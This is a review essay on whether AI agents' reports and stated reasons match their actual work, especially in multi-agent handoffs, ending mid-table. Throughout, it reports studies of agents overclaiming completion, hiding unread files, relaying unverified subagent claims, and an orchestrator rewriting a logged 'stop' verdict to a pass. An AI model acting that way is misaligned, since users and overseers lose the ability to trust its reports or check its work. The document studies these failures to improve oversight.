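In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to check a whole explanation instead of one concept. For each sentence of a reasoning trace, they select a few important tokens and identify which internal features contributed to what the model wrote there. They build one graph from these internal connections and another from the model's representations of the sentences. The more the two graphs differ, the more likely the method is to classify the trace as unfaithful. The method outperformed earlier detectors on four sets of examples.

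This is closer to what an orchestrator would want to know about a stated reason, but the method's examples are labeled using observable signs that a trace is unfaithful, because nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answer. The internal graphs are also approximations, since the tracing runs on a simplified stand-in for parts of the model. And the method compares a model's computation with a trace written sentence by sentence on the way to an answer, so a five-word message sent after the work was finished would give it much less to compare.

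## Whether reports of work done match the record

An inspector can check an agent's report of what it did against the tool log, which the agent does not write. This doesn't require reading the agent's activations or running it again. Suppose an agent reports, "I read the quotes from A, B and C." If the log contains no call that opened C's quote, and the quote was not in the prompt, the report is false. The log has no entry for a stated reason, because the model makes its choice in the time between calls.

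Claims about outcomes are harder to check than claims about actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a coding agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only text searches of the test files. The agent had not run the tests, though they may well have passed. A log can support a claim like this only if the agent did something that would have revealed the outcome.

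### How much a final report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's stated plan, its tool log and its last message to the user in 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each last message into claims. Fixed rules then matched about half of the claims to log entries, and a model handled most of the rest.

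They define omission as the share of log entries that no claim refers to. If *L* is the log and *R* the report,

omission = 1 − (entries in *L* that some claim in *R* matches) / (all entries in *L*).

Suppose the purchasing subagent's log has eight entries. The subagent opened the three quotes, searched the web twice for repair costs, read last year's order, saved a comparison and opened A's quote again. It then reports, "I read last year's order and saved a comparison." These two claims match two of the eight entries, so omission is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

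In the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, the report left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. In another test, a model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The first figure, for omission, is high largely because of how the researchers count. They match each claim to at most one log entry. If the subagent added "I read all three quotes", omission would fall only to 0.625, although the new sentence covers at least three entries. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims. For a four-claim report on a 59-action session, omission cannot fall below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93, however informative the report is. The researchers also compare each session's whole log with only its last message, and the agent may have reported some of the work in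 earlier messages.

Omission was also a poor sign of trouble, since its rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written. Most of what these reports left out was probably not worth including, because few readers would want a list of all 59 actions.

### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

A more troubling result concerns sessions in which the agent departed from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of one sequence appears in another in the same order. With LCS for the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share, the two measures are

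divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

Divergence is zero if the agent carried out every planned step in order. Repair is positive if the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Suppose the purchasing subagent planned to read the quotes, search the web for repair costs and write a comparison, but skipped the search. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. If its report lists all three steps anyway, repair is 1 − 2/3, also 1/3. If the report lists only the two steps the subagent took, repair is zero.

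Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair score was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But repair scores rose as agents diverged further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this link may come from the measures themselves, since one compares the plan with the log and the other compares the report with the same log. A log with only one or two types of action will match both the plan and the report badly, which raises both scores. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the effect barely shrank, but the range of actions in the log could still contribute to it. The scores also measure mismatches in the order of broad types of action, so a positive score does not prove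 that a report contains a false claim.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count false claims. The model that matched claims to the log also judged whether the log supported them, and it found 35.3% unsupported. To check the model, the researchers judged 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, but the researchers accepted only 36%. Agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure, but they suspect the true rate is higher, because most of the model's errors were accepting claims the log didn't support. The same leniency would make their omission figure too low, because the model would count too many actions as reported.

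### Claims that go beyond the record

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Peking University and Microsoft, covers 435 work reports from randomly selected sessions in the same collection. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained more than one.

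The researchers call a claim "unfaithful" when it conflicts with the agent's records or goes beyond what the records establish. "Unsupported" is a clearer word here, because the label doesn't concern whether a stated reason is the real cause of a decision. To apply it, they needed evidence against the claim or an assertion that clearly exceeded the evidence, so a missing test was not enough. Their figure is close to the earlier study's 35.3% only by coincidence, because one is a share of reports and the other a share of claims.

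To learn what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to two categories, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to a different repository from the one the user was waiting on |
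| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

In most of these cases the agent had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it sent the changes to the wrong place. Checking the tests would not have revealed the error, which was in the agent's claim about what the work had achieved.

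The third category is the closest to a stated reason because it consists mostly of claims about why something happened, but these claims explain the software's behaviour, not the agent's. For example, someone can test whether an audio component causes silence by replacing it, and the agent has no special knowledge of the answer.

The shares describe mistakes that users noticed and agents conceded, which may not be typical. Users can easily spot a wrong count or a feature that still doesn't work, but they might never challenge a subtler error. The 37.24% comes from the random sample, so it does not have this problem, but it could be too low because the annotators left claims unresolved where records were missing. All the sessions come from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

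Users also complain about agents that report actions they have not taken. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit posts, and 679 of them (10.3%) concerned this problem. People post about experiences that annoy them, so the posts are evidence that users are familiar with the problem, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

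When agents' reports are wrong, they seem mostly to overstate the work done. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a receiver can usually believe a report of failure, while a report of success needs more checking.

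### When leaving something out misleads

The purchasing subagent can leave out that it opened A's quote twice, and no reader will mind. But if it leaves out that it never opened C's quote, the orchestrator will probably assume the subagent compared all three suppliers, as instructed. An omission misleads when it leaves readers with a false belief about something they need to know. What they need to know usually depends on what they asked for. An omission score of 0.9 cannot distinguish these cases because it gives every log entry the same weight.

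Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench, a test in which the user explicitly asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The five tasks range from a security audit of 100 files to a planning exercise with 519 documents. The researchers also asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files was leaving out something the user wanted to know.

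The study tested twelve models, running each task 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if a tool had brought even one line unique to that file into the agent's context. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%), although every collection fitted within every proprietary model's context window.

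A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had and had not read. The judge sorted the 774 incomplete reviews into three groups.

- In 409 runs (52.8%), the agent falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers call this an explicit overclaim.
- In 213 runs (27.5%), the agent made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap.
- In 152 runs (19.6%), the agent admitted that it had not read everything.

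Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, as misleading. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 either overclaimed or disclosed the gap, while Grok-4.6 overclaimed in 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in 54.

In the most blatant example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other examples are less clear. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but the model had never opened 85 of the modules, and compiling a file does not put its text in the model's context. Gemini opened 24 of 519 planning documents and reported that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets", filtering them for urgent dates and priorities. The judge classed this as an undisclosed gap, though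 some readers would take the word "filtering" as a disclosure.

The judge repeated every judgment eight times and gave the same verdict each time in 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or only failed to disclose a gap, so the combined figure for both problems is steadier than the figure for either one. These repeats measure the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

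Agents that left files unopened missed more defects. The researchers had planted these defects in the files before running any agents; one was a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but they had warned their readers.

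A log entry showing that an agent opened a file also doesn't prove that the agent read all of it. In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the text. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, in some runs it certified the proof, restated the faulty step in corrected form, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The log would show that the model had received every line, but not whether it had checked them. Claims such as "I reviewed" and "I checked" combine an action that the log records with mental work that it doesn't.

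The overall rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. A purchasing subagent with three quotes to read would be much less likely to skip one. The more general finding is that when agents did skip files, most either hid the gap or didn't mention it, even though the researchers had asked about scope.

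### Requiring and forbidding subagents

In most of these runs, the agent that wrote the report had done all the reading itself. A separate experiment in the study's appendix tested delegation with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. In half of its 1,200 runs, the agent had to give substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine their findings, and in the other half it was not allowed to use subagents. The tasks and files were otherwise identical. A file counted as read if any agent in the run had opened it.

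| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one file unread | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Explicit overclaims, among those runs | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports, among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

(The fourth row follows from the first and third.)

Delegating to subagents led the agents to read more, find more of the defects, and produce fewer misleading reports in total. But when a gap remained, the final report was less likely to disclose it. Reports disclosed the gap in 12 of the 195 incomplete reviews with subagents, compared with 66 of the 342 without. This drop occurred mainly in the Claude models. The GPT models' reports were misleading in more than 90% of incomplete reviews with or without subagents, so they had little room to get worse.

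The two groups of incomplete reviews are not strictly comparable. With subagents, the average run covered 97.3% of the files, so many of the gaps were probably small. An agent that missed two files out of 240 may be less likely to notice the gap, or to think it worth mentioning, than one that missed half of them.

The orchestrator may not have known that the work was incomplete. An agent that works alone has a record in its context of which files it opened, and that record would contradict a false claim that it had read them all. An orchestrator may have only its subagents' messages. If a subagent skips ten files and reports that it has finished its share, the orchestrator can write a false report with no evidence that it is false. The subagents could also have disclosed their gaps and the orchestrator left them out, or the orchestrator might have failed to assign some files to anyone. Smyth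 and colleagues judged only the final reports to the user, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations. The messages between agents in the required-delegation runs would, so they are an obvious place to look next.

### How far this applies to messages between agents

All three studies examined reports addressed to users. Yang and colleagues list the condensed summaries that subagents return to an orchestrator as a subject for future work. There is good reason to expect similar problems in those summaries, because the same models write them, usually in the same harness, and a subagent's final message serves much the same purpose as a final reply to a user. An orchestrator is also less able to catch mistakes, because in a design like Claude Code's it receives only the final message, whereas a developer can open the log or try the program.

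Applying these rates to subagents is risky for other reasons too. Subagents usually get smaller tasks, so they have fewer chances to stop early. Training may also affect the two kinds of report differently. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because graders have rewarded work that looked finished. They cite OpenAI's account of its o3 model, which attributes the model's false claims about its actions to this kind of grading. The pressure to overclaim might be weaker for subagents if developers mainly grade what users see, but just as strong if they grade subagents' messages the same way.

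One of Yang and colleagues' cases is a warning against assuming that the error starts with the subagent. In the case of the silent audio, a delegated assessment had suggested that a component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as a fact that the component's output carried no audio. The doubt was lost after the handoff, so the user received a less accurate account than the one that had been available. (Anthropic has acknowledged a related fault in Claude Opus 5, which can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.)

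The few studies of text passed between agents mostly look at what the text leaves out. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines coding agents that take over interrupted tasks from other agents. Compact notes sometimes described the work in general terms but left out an exact command or warning that the next agent needed. On one task, the successor succeeded when it had the first agent's full record and failed with either of two kinds of notes. In other cases, the full record was so detailed that the successor wasted effort sorting through old dead ends, so including everything does not reliably solve the problem.

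*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests what happens to an instruction to stop when a handoff rewords it. When the next agent received the restriction directly, nothing was lost. When the handoff put a deadline before the restriction, a model that audited the results found a loss in 28.3% of 120 cases. The receiver might then continue work it should have stopped, even though the message contained no false claim about what anyone had done. This omission is misleading, and a comparison with the sender's tool log would probably miss it because the message left out a rule rather than an action.

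Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, come closest to checking subagents' work against a record. They studied their own use of Claude Code on nine jobs, including software, books and a research paper. An orchestrator gave each task to a new subagent, with a list of the files the subagent could change. After each group of tasks, the orchestrator compared the files in the project folder with an inventory taken at the start of the round, looking for changes that no task had declared.

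Undeclared changes turned up in 11 of 247 checks. Only one of the 11 came from a subagent acting on its own initiative, when it ran an extra test that left temporary files behind. Six came from a program that synchronised the files with online storage, and three from the orchestrator's own edits. The subagents also reported some departures the check could not have caught, such as files they wrote outside the project folder. In these cases their messages contained accurate information about their own lapses, which is mildly encouraging. But the check tested whether subagents had kept to their permitted files, not whether their messages were true, and nobody knows how many departures they left out. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers had designed the workflow and were its only users.

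The record was the weak point because it was also an agent's report. The orchestrator both ran the checks and logged the results. It recorded some undeclared changes as clean. In one round it logged that the work had to stop, and seconds later ran a script to change that verdict to a pass. The original entry remained only because the script edited the wrong row.

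## What the receiving agent does with stated reasons

A bad reason does less harm if the agent that receives it notices the problem. Zhang and Wu tested whether receivers do by changing only the reason in a handoff. Their system has three roles. A retriever finds passages of evidence, a reasoner proposes an answer with a rationale, and a verifier reads all of this, gives a final answer and judges whether the evidence supports it. DeepSeek V4 Flash played both the reasoner and the verifier.

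### Changing only the reason

The 400 questions came from three public collections and required the model to combine several facts. The verifier handled each question five times: once with no rationale, once with the reasoner's original, once with a harmless paraphrase, once with a version that swapped one key detail (such as a name, date or place), and once with a version that implied a different answer from the one proposed. A language model wrote the altered versions.

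The original rationales barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, but the corrupted ones greatly affected the verifier's judgment of support. The table shows how often that judgment differed from the one the verifier made with the original rationale.

| Questions and instruction | Paraphrase | One detail swapped | Different answer implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, asked to check the rationale | 4.0% | 41.0% | 42.5% |
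| HotpotQA, asked to check the rationale | 1.0% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, asked to check the rationale | 2.0% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| MuSiQue, asked only about the answer | 2.5% | 17.5% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA, asked only about the answer | 0.0% | 10.0% | 21.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, asked only about the answer | 0.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% |

Repeating the original condition changed the judgment in only 1.5% of cases, so chance doesn't explain these figures. Paraphrasing also made little difference, which suggests that the verifier was reacting to errors rather than wording. It reacted to errors even when nobody had asked it to consider the rationale, though much less often.

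The verifier's final answers were more stable. When the rationales were corrupted and the verifier was told to check them, its answers changed in 2% to 30% of cases, and most changes in its judgment of support left the answer unchanged. In one case the verifier kept a correct answer but judged it unsupported, because the corrupted rationale placed Fiorello La Guardia in Chicago instead of New York. Whether such a judgment is a mistake depends on what the receiver needs. An orchestrator that only has to buy the right laptops would lose a good recommendation by rejecting it over a misquoted warranty. But if it is going to show the explanation to a person, it should reject one that misquotes the warranty.

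### How often a bad reason gets through

The verifier accepted many corrupted rationales even when instructed to check. On HotpotQA, it judged every answer supported when it saw the original rationale, 66% when the rationale had a swapped detail, and 65% when the rationale implied a different answer. On the other two collections, it accepted 42% to 48% of the outputs with corrupted rationales.

Some of these acceptances were reasonable, because not every alteration introduced a real error. Human reviewers audited 48 corrupted rationales and found real errors in 42. The verifier had accepted 16 of those 42. In another 13, it had rejected a correct answer because of the rationale. In the rest, the corruption had also affected the answer or the rejection was appropriate.

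A human annotator then judged a separate set of outputs without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The annotator agreed with 19 of the verifier's 20 rejections of corrupted outputs, but only one of its 10 acceptances. The sample is small, and Zhang and Wu chose the cases to be informative rather than typical, but the results suggest that a verifier's objection to a reason is better evidence than its approval.

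The verifier could often detect the fault when it judged the reason separately. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the researchers replaced the single judgment with separate judgments of whether the answer, the rationale and the whole output were supported. The verifier now approved only 12% of the rationales with a swapped detail and 11% of those that implied a different answer, although it still judged the answer supported in 90% and 84% of cases, respectively. Of the 131 corrupted outputs it had accepted under the single judgment, it now faulted the rationale in 109. An orchestrator that checks only whether a recommendation is sound may therefore miss errors it can detect.

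Results also varied widely between verifiers. On HotpotQA, corrupted rationales changed the judgment in 75% to 77% of cases for Qwen3.7 Plus, 28% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2% to 8% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers suggest that R1 may have judged support from the evidence and ignored the rationale. If so, a bad rationale is unlikely to mislead R1, but a person can't use R1's approval to judge whether a rationale is good.

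In this study, a "faithful" rationale is one that agrees with the evidence, regardless of what led the reasoner to its answer. The researchers also found 11 unfaithful rationales among 100 that had not been tampered with, 8 of them among the 34 from MuSiQue. But a rationale that agrees with the evidence can still be a rationalisation, and a verifier like this one would find nothing wrong with "A, because of its warranty".

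### Receivers with nothing to check against

Zhang and Wu's verifier always had the evidence, which an orchestrator often lacks. The debating agents that Batra and colleagues studied are closer to an orchestrator's position, because they had only the question, their own earlier answer and their peers' messages. To find out which part of a message influenced the receiver, the researchers gave it its peers' full messages, only their final answers, only their reasoning, or no messages. As in the truncation experiment, they measured the receiver's preference before it wrote any reasoning of its own.

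If *X* is the receiver's previous answer and *Y* the answer of a peer that disagrees, the measure is

*m* = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each option. On Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' bare answers raised *m* by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of *Y* over *X* by about 1.8. Their reasoning raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. On Llama, the researchers report 66% for questions about values.

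These shares may overstate the effect of the arguments themselves. The researchers removed the line with the final answer, but reasoning usually indicates its conclusion along the way, so the edited version probably still contained many of the answers. That version was also longer.

The finding is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result that about two-thirds of the switches they linked to peers needed no argument. A bare answer may be enough to change the answer of an agent that is nearly undecided, while reasoning pushes it further. Reasoning probably also matters more to agents that, like these, cannot look anything up.

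An agent can be moved by a reason without checking it. Batra and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing who had supposedly written a message. The prompt contained one text labelled as the receiver's own previous opinion and another labelled as a peer's, and they swapped the two texts without rewording either. Putting the peer's text under the "own opinion" label moved the receiver towards it by 0.75 in log-odds on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma, which roughly doubled the odds on Qwen and nearly quadrupled them on Gemma. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

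The receivers were weighing something besides the argument, since an argument's merits don't depend on its author. If an agent takes over another's conversation and sees the earlier agent's messages as its own, it may accept them more readily than it would accept the same text from a named colleague, though the experiment did not test this.

Another experiment described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the stated record moved the receiver more than changing the status did on all three models (0.56 versus 0.08 on Qwen, 0.88 versus 0.01 on Llama, and 1.91 versus 0.79 on Gemma). A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

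Favouring a good track record over a title is sensible, but the receivers could not tell whether the record was real. The researchers had written it into the prompt. An agent that trusts such descriptions will be easy to mislead if senders, or whoever writes the prompts, can supply their own.

If receivers were good at rejecting bad reasons, debate should correct many errors and rarely spread them. After three rounds, the majority vote was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear gain for Llama. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

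The researchers also estimated how many independent opinions the three agents amounted to. If ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they answer correctly, the number is

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

which is 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, the estimate after twelve rounds was between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. An orchestrator that counted their three agreeing messages as three pieces of evidence would be badly mistaken.

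### Doubt that disappears at the handoff

A receiver would have more reason to check a claim if it knew the sender was unsure. Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a sender passes on an uncertain decision in a form that looks settled, and the receiver trusts it too much. In one invented example, an agent needs to know where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. Its search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent reports only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, so the next agent doesn't learn that the question was ambiguous.

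The paper also gives a numerical example. One agent assigns probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% to three search queries, and a second assigns 36%, 34% and 30% to the same three. Both send the first query, although the entropy of their choices is 0.33 bits for the first agent and 1.58 bits for the second, close to the maximum for three options. A receiver that estimates the sender's doubt from the query alone must give both agents the same estimate. The receiver may later notice that the search results are weak, but it cannot recover how close the decision was.

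The researchers' small test on Qwen-1.5B suggests how much of the sender's doubt a message could preserve. They scored each kind of handoff on how well it picked out the questions on which the model's answers varied widely, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answer alone scored 0.62. Adding a numerical score raised this to 0.67, adding a description of the doubt in words raised it to 0.79, and adding information from the model's activations raised it to 0.87.

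The result for words may be more useful in practice than the result for activations, which Shi and colleagues emphasise. A written description closed about two-thirds of the gap between the bare answer and the activations, and it works between agents from different companies. The test used one small model and a program trained to detect uncertainty. It doesn't show that an orchestrator would act on a warning, although the researchers also report that every receiving model they tested was less overconfident when it got some signal of uncertainty.

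A written warning helps the receiving agent only if the sender includes it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated review of about one and a half million episodes from the model's training. The clearest worrying pattern was confident final answers that the model's reasoning trace could not support. In one episode, Opus 5 guessed B on a cube-folding puzzle because, according to its trace, the puzzle looked familiar. Its final answer said that only one option kept the diagonals consistent where the faces met, an analysis it had not carried out.

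Here the model left out its doubt and gave a reason in its place. In a rarer example from monitoring of internal use, Opus 5 calculated a company's working capital as 3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed that the expected answer was 3,600, then decided in its trace to leave out a subtotal that would have exposed the inconsistency. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Neither example is a handoff between agents, but an agent receiving such a message would have a polished reason and, in the working-capital case, would lack the subtotal it needed to catch the error.

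### A claim passed down a chain

A claim can pass through several agents before anyone acts on it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested what happens to plain facts along the way. Each brief contained twelve invented facts about a job, such as the ticket's owner, the deadline and the budget. Six agents rewrote the brief in turn, each seeing only the previous agent's message and told to pass on everything. They used one of five formats, ranging from free prose to JSON, a structured format with fixed labels. A separate grading step then tested how many facts a reader could recover.

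With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six rewrites in every format. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, 61% to 82% survived, depending on the format. In JSON, the Qwen model kept 80% of the facts after the first rewrite and lost another 4.7 points over the next five, while in free prose it lost 21.8 points over the same five. It kept the most facts when it wrote prose under an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, with the share falling from 96% to 82%.

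Zeng then replaced the ticket owner's name with a wrong one after the third rewrite and let the small model continue. The wrong name was still in the last message in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In copies of the chains without the error, the true name survived in 86% to 100%. The relay preserved true and false names about equally well, which is what "faithful" means in the paper's title. The error did no detectable damage to the other facts.

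No receiver could have corrected that name, because nothing else in the brief contradicted it, so the agents weren't necessarily careless. But the result shows that a claim's survival through several agents is no evidence that any of them checked it. If the purchasing subagent misreads A's warranty as five years and two more agents repeat the figure, the person at the end has three matching messages that all rely on the same misreading of the quote.

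Zeng's briefs stated every fact as certain, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would keep a word like "probably". A strong model that has to repeat everything might well do so. But most handoffs condense the work, and a hedge is easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without it, as in Yang and colleagues' case of the silent audio.

Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on claims in this way. Before publishing the system card, the company gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to internal discussions, and asked it to look for important omissions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. It cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic published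 the review, called it "broadly reasonable", and said it planned to analyse settings with several agents in future.

The review gives no rate, so it is evidence that the behaviour occurs but not that it is common. Mythos 5 could also use subagents for the review, and its published summary doesn't indicate which findings it checked itself.

An orchestrator can reasonably relay some claims without checking them, since it would gain little by delegating if it repeated all of its subagents' work. The problem for the user is not knowing which claims the orchestrator has checked. If it writes "A has the longest warranty", it seems to have confirmed the claim, even if it never opened a quote. It can avoid this by naming the source, as in "The purchasing subagent reports that A has the longest warranty".

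## Whether hidden context defeats inspection of the whole system

An orchestrator usually has to judge its subagents by their messages. Someone investigating afterwards may be able to collect much more, including every agent's instructions, tool log and reasoning trace. Splitting a task among agents can help the investigator by putting more of the process in writing, but it can also make the work harder by scattering those records across many places.

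### How splitting a task can help

The argument that hidden context helps inspection predates today's agents. In the late 2010s, the non-profit Ought took up factored cognition, the study of whether workers can solve a hard problem by breaking it into small questions. Each worker sees one question and perhaps a few earlier answers, so anything that passes between workers has to be in writing. An inspector who doubts the final answer can follow the questions down to the one that was answered wrongly and check it without understanding the rest.

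For the laptop purchase, an orchestrator could have one subagent extract the price from each quote, another estimate three years of repair costs, and a third add the numbers and pick the lowest total. If the third never saw the suppliers' names, an instruction to favour supplier A could not affect its choice. The inspector could check the prices against the quotes and redo the sums.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. A model broke a question into subquestions, answered each in a separate context and combined the answers. On several measures like those Lanham and colleagues used, its written reasoning was more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought, though it lost some of the accuracy that chain of thought adds. The subquestions were short and the model had no tools, so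 the result supports the principle but doesn't show that it holds for working agents.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue more broadly in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that if an agent stores its goals, plans and observations as text and consults that text before it acts, we can understand it much as we understand other people, by what it wants and believes. An inspector can read the agent's plan and change its behaviour by editing the plan. The argument is most convincing when the agent's later behaviour depends on the text. A handoff message meets that condition if the receiver has no other link to the sender's work, as the data-processing inequality showed.

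Many commercial systems also hide less context than the general argument suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries to describe the market in mid-2026, and had not yet seen any that deliberately connected different agents across business functions through explicit protocols. In narrow systems, such as those that answer customers' questions, one agent often passes the entire original context to a specialist, and only one agent may be active at a time.

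These advantages depend on how the designer splits the task. In factored cognition, each worker's context is short and on record, but the purchasing subagent has its own tools, a system prompt that the orchestrator never sees, and perhaps a long working history. Dividing the work also gives whoever writes the questions a lot of influence. If the orchestrator never asks about price, honest and correct answers to all its questions could still favour A.

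### When no single log holds the reason

Reid and colleagues make the opposing case. They describe "distributed multi-agent state", in which the reasoning behind a decision is spread across several agents' contexts and the handoffs between them, so no single log contains all of it. A reviewer may struggle to work out what happened in the system as a whole, even when every individual action is recorded and readable.

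They describe three ways an attempt to find the cause of an outcome can fail. The record may be incomplete or fragmented. It may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from a combination of actions that were each reasonable. They call this last case diffuse causation, and argue that only the participating agents as a group can then be held responsible.

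Suppose, in a different version of the laptop purchase, that the subagent has no instruction to favour anyone but must keep its reports to one line. The orchestrator must approve any recommendation unless it costs over 5% more than the cheapest quote. The subagent picks A for its warranty and reports, "A, because of its warranty." A costs $3,000 more than B, or almost 8%, but the message doesn't mention prices, so the orchestrator approves the order. The stated reason is faithful and the subagent did as it was told, yet the company has broken its own rule. Nobody could explain this from the subagent's instructions alone, but someone who read both agents' instructions together would probably see the problem quickly.

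Inspection is harder when two private contexts each contain a sufficient cause of the action. Suppose the subagent and the orchestrator both have instructions to favour A. If an inspector deletes the subagent's instruction and runs the system again, the subagent recommends B, but the orchestrator overrules it and buys from A. If the inspector restores that instruction and deletes the orchestrator's, the subagent recommends A and the orchestrator agrees. The order is the same in both tests, so neither instruction seems to have affected it, and the inspector has to delete both to see that they did. With ten agents and one suspicious line in each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to try. Nobody would try them all, so the inspector would need other evidence, such as the reasoning traces, to decide where to start.

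The problem is worse when the contexts belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's records would show a valid agreement, the buyer's access system would show a limit of $10,000, and the agent's own context would still contain the $20,000 limit. An inspector would need all three, with the time of each change, to explain the purchase.

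These examples suggest that hidden context obstructs inspection mainly when nobody can collect all the agents' contexts. Even an inspector who has them all may have too much material to review or too many possible causes to test.

### What each level of access can settle

In the original example, the subagent's system prompt contains the line "favour supplier A", and its message is "A, because of its warranty." The table shows what an inspector could learn about that message as the inspector's access increases. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

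| What the inspector has | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
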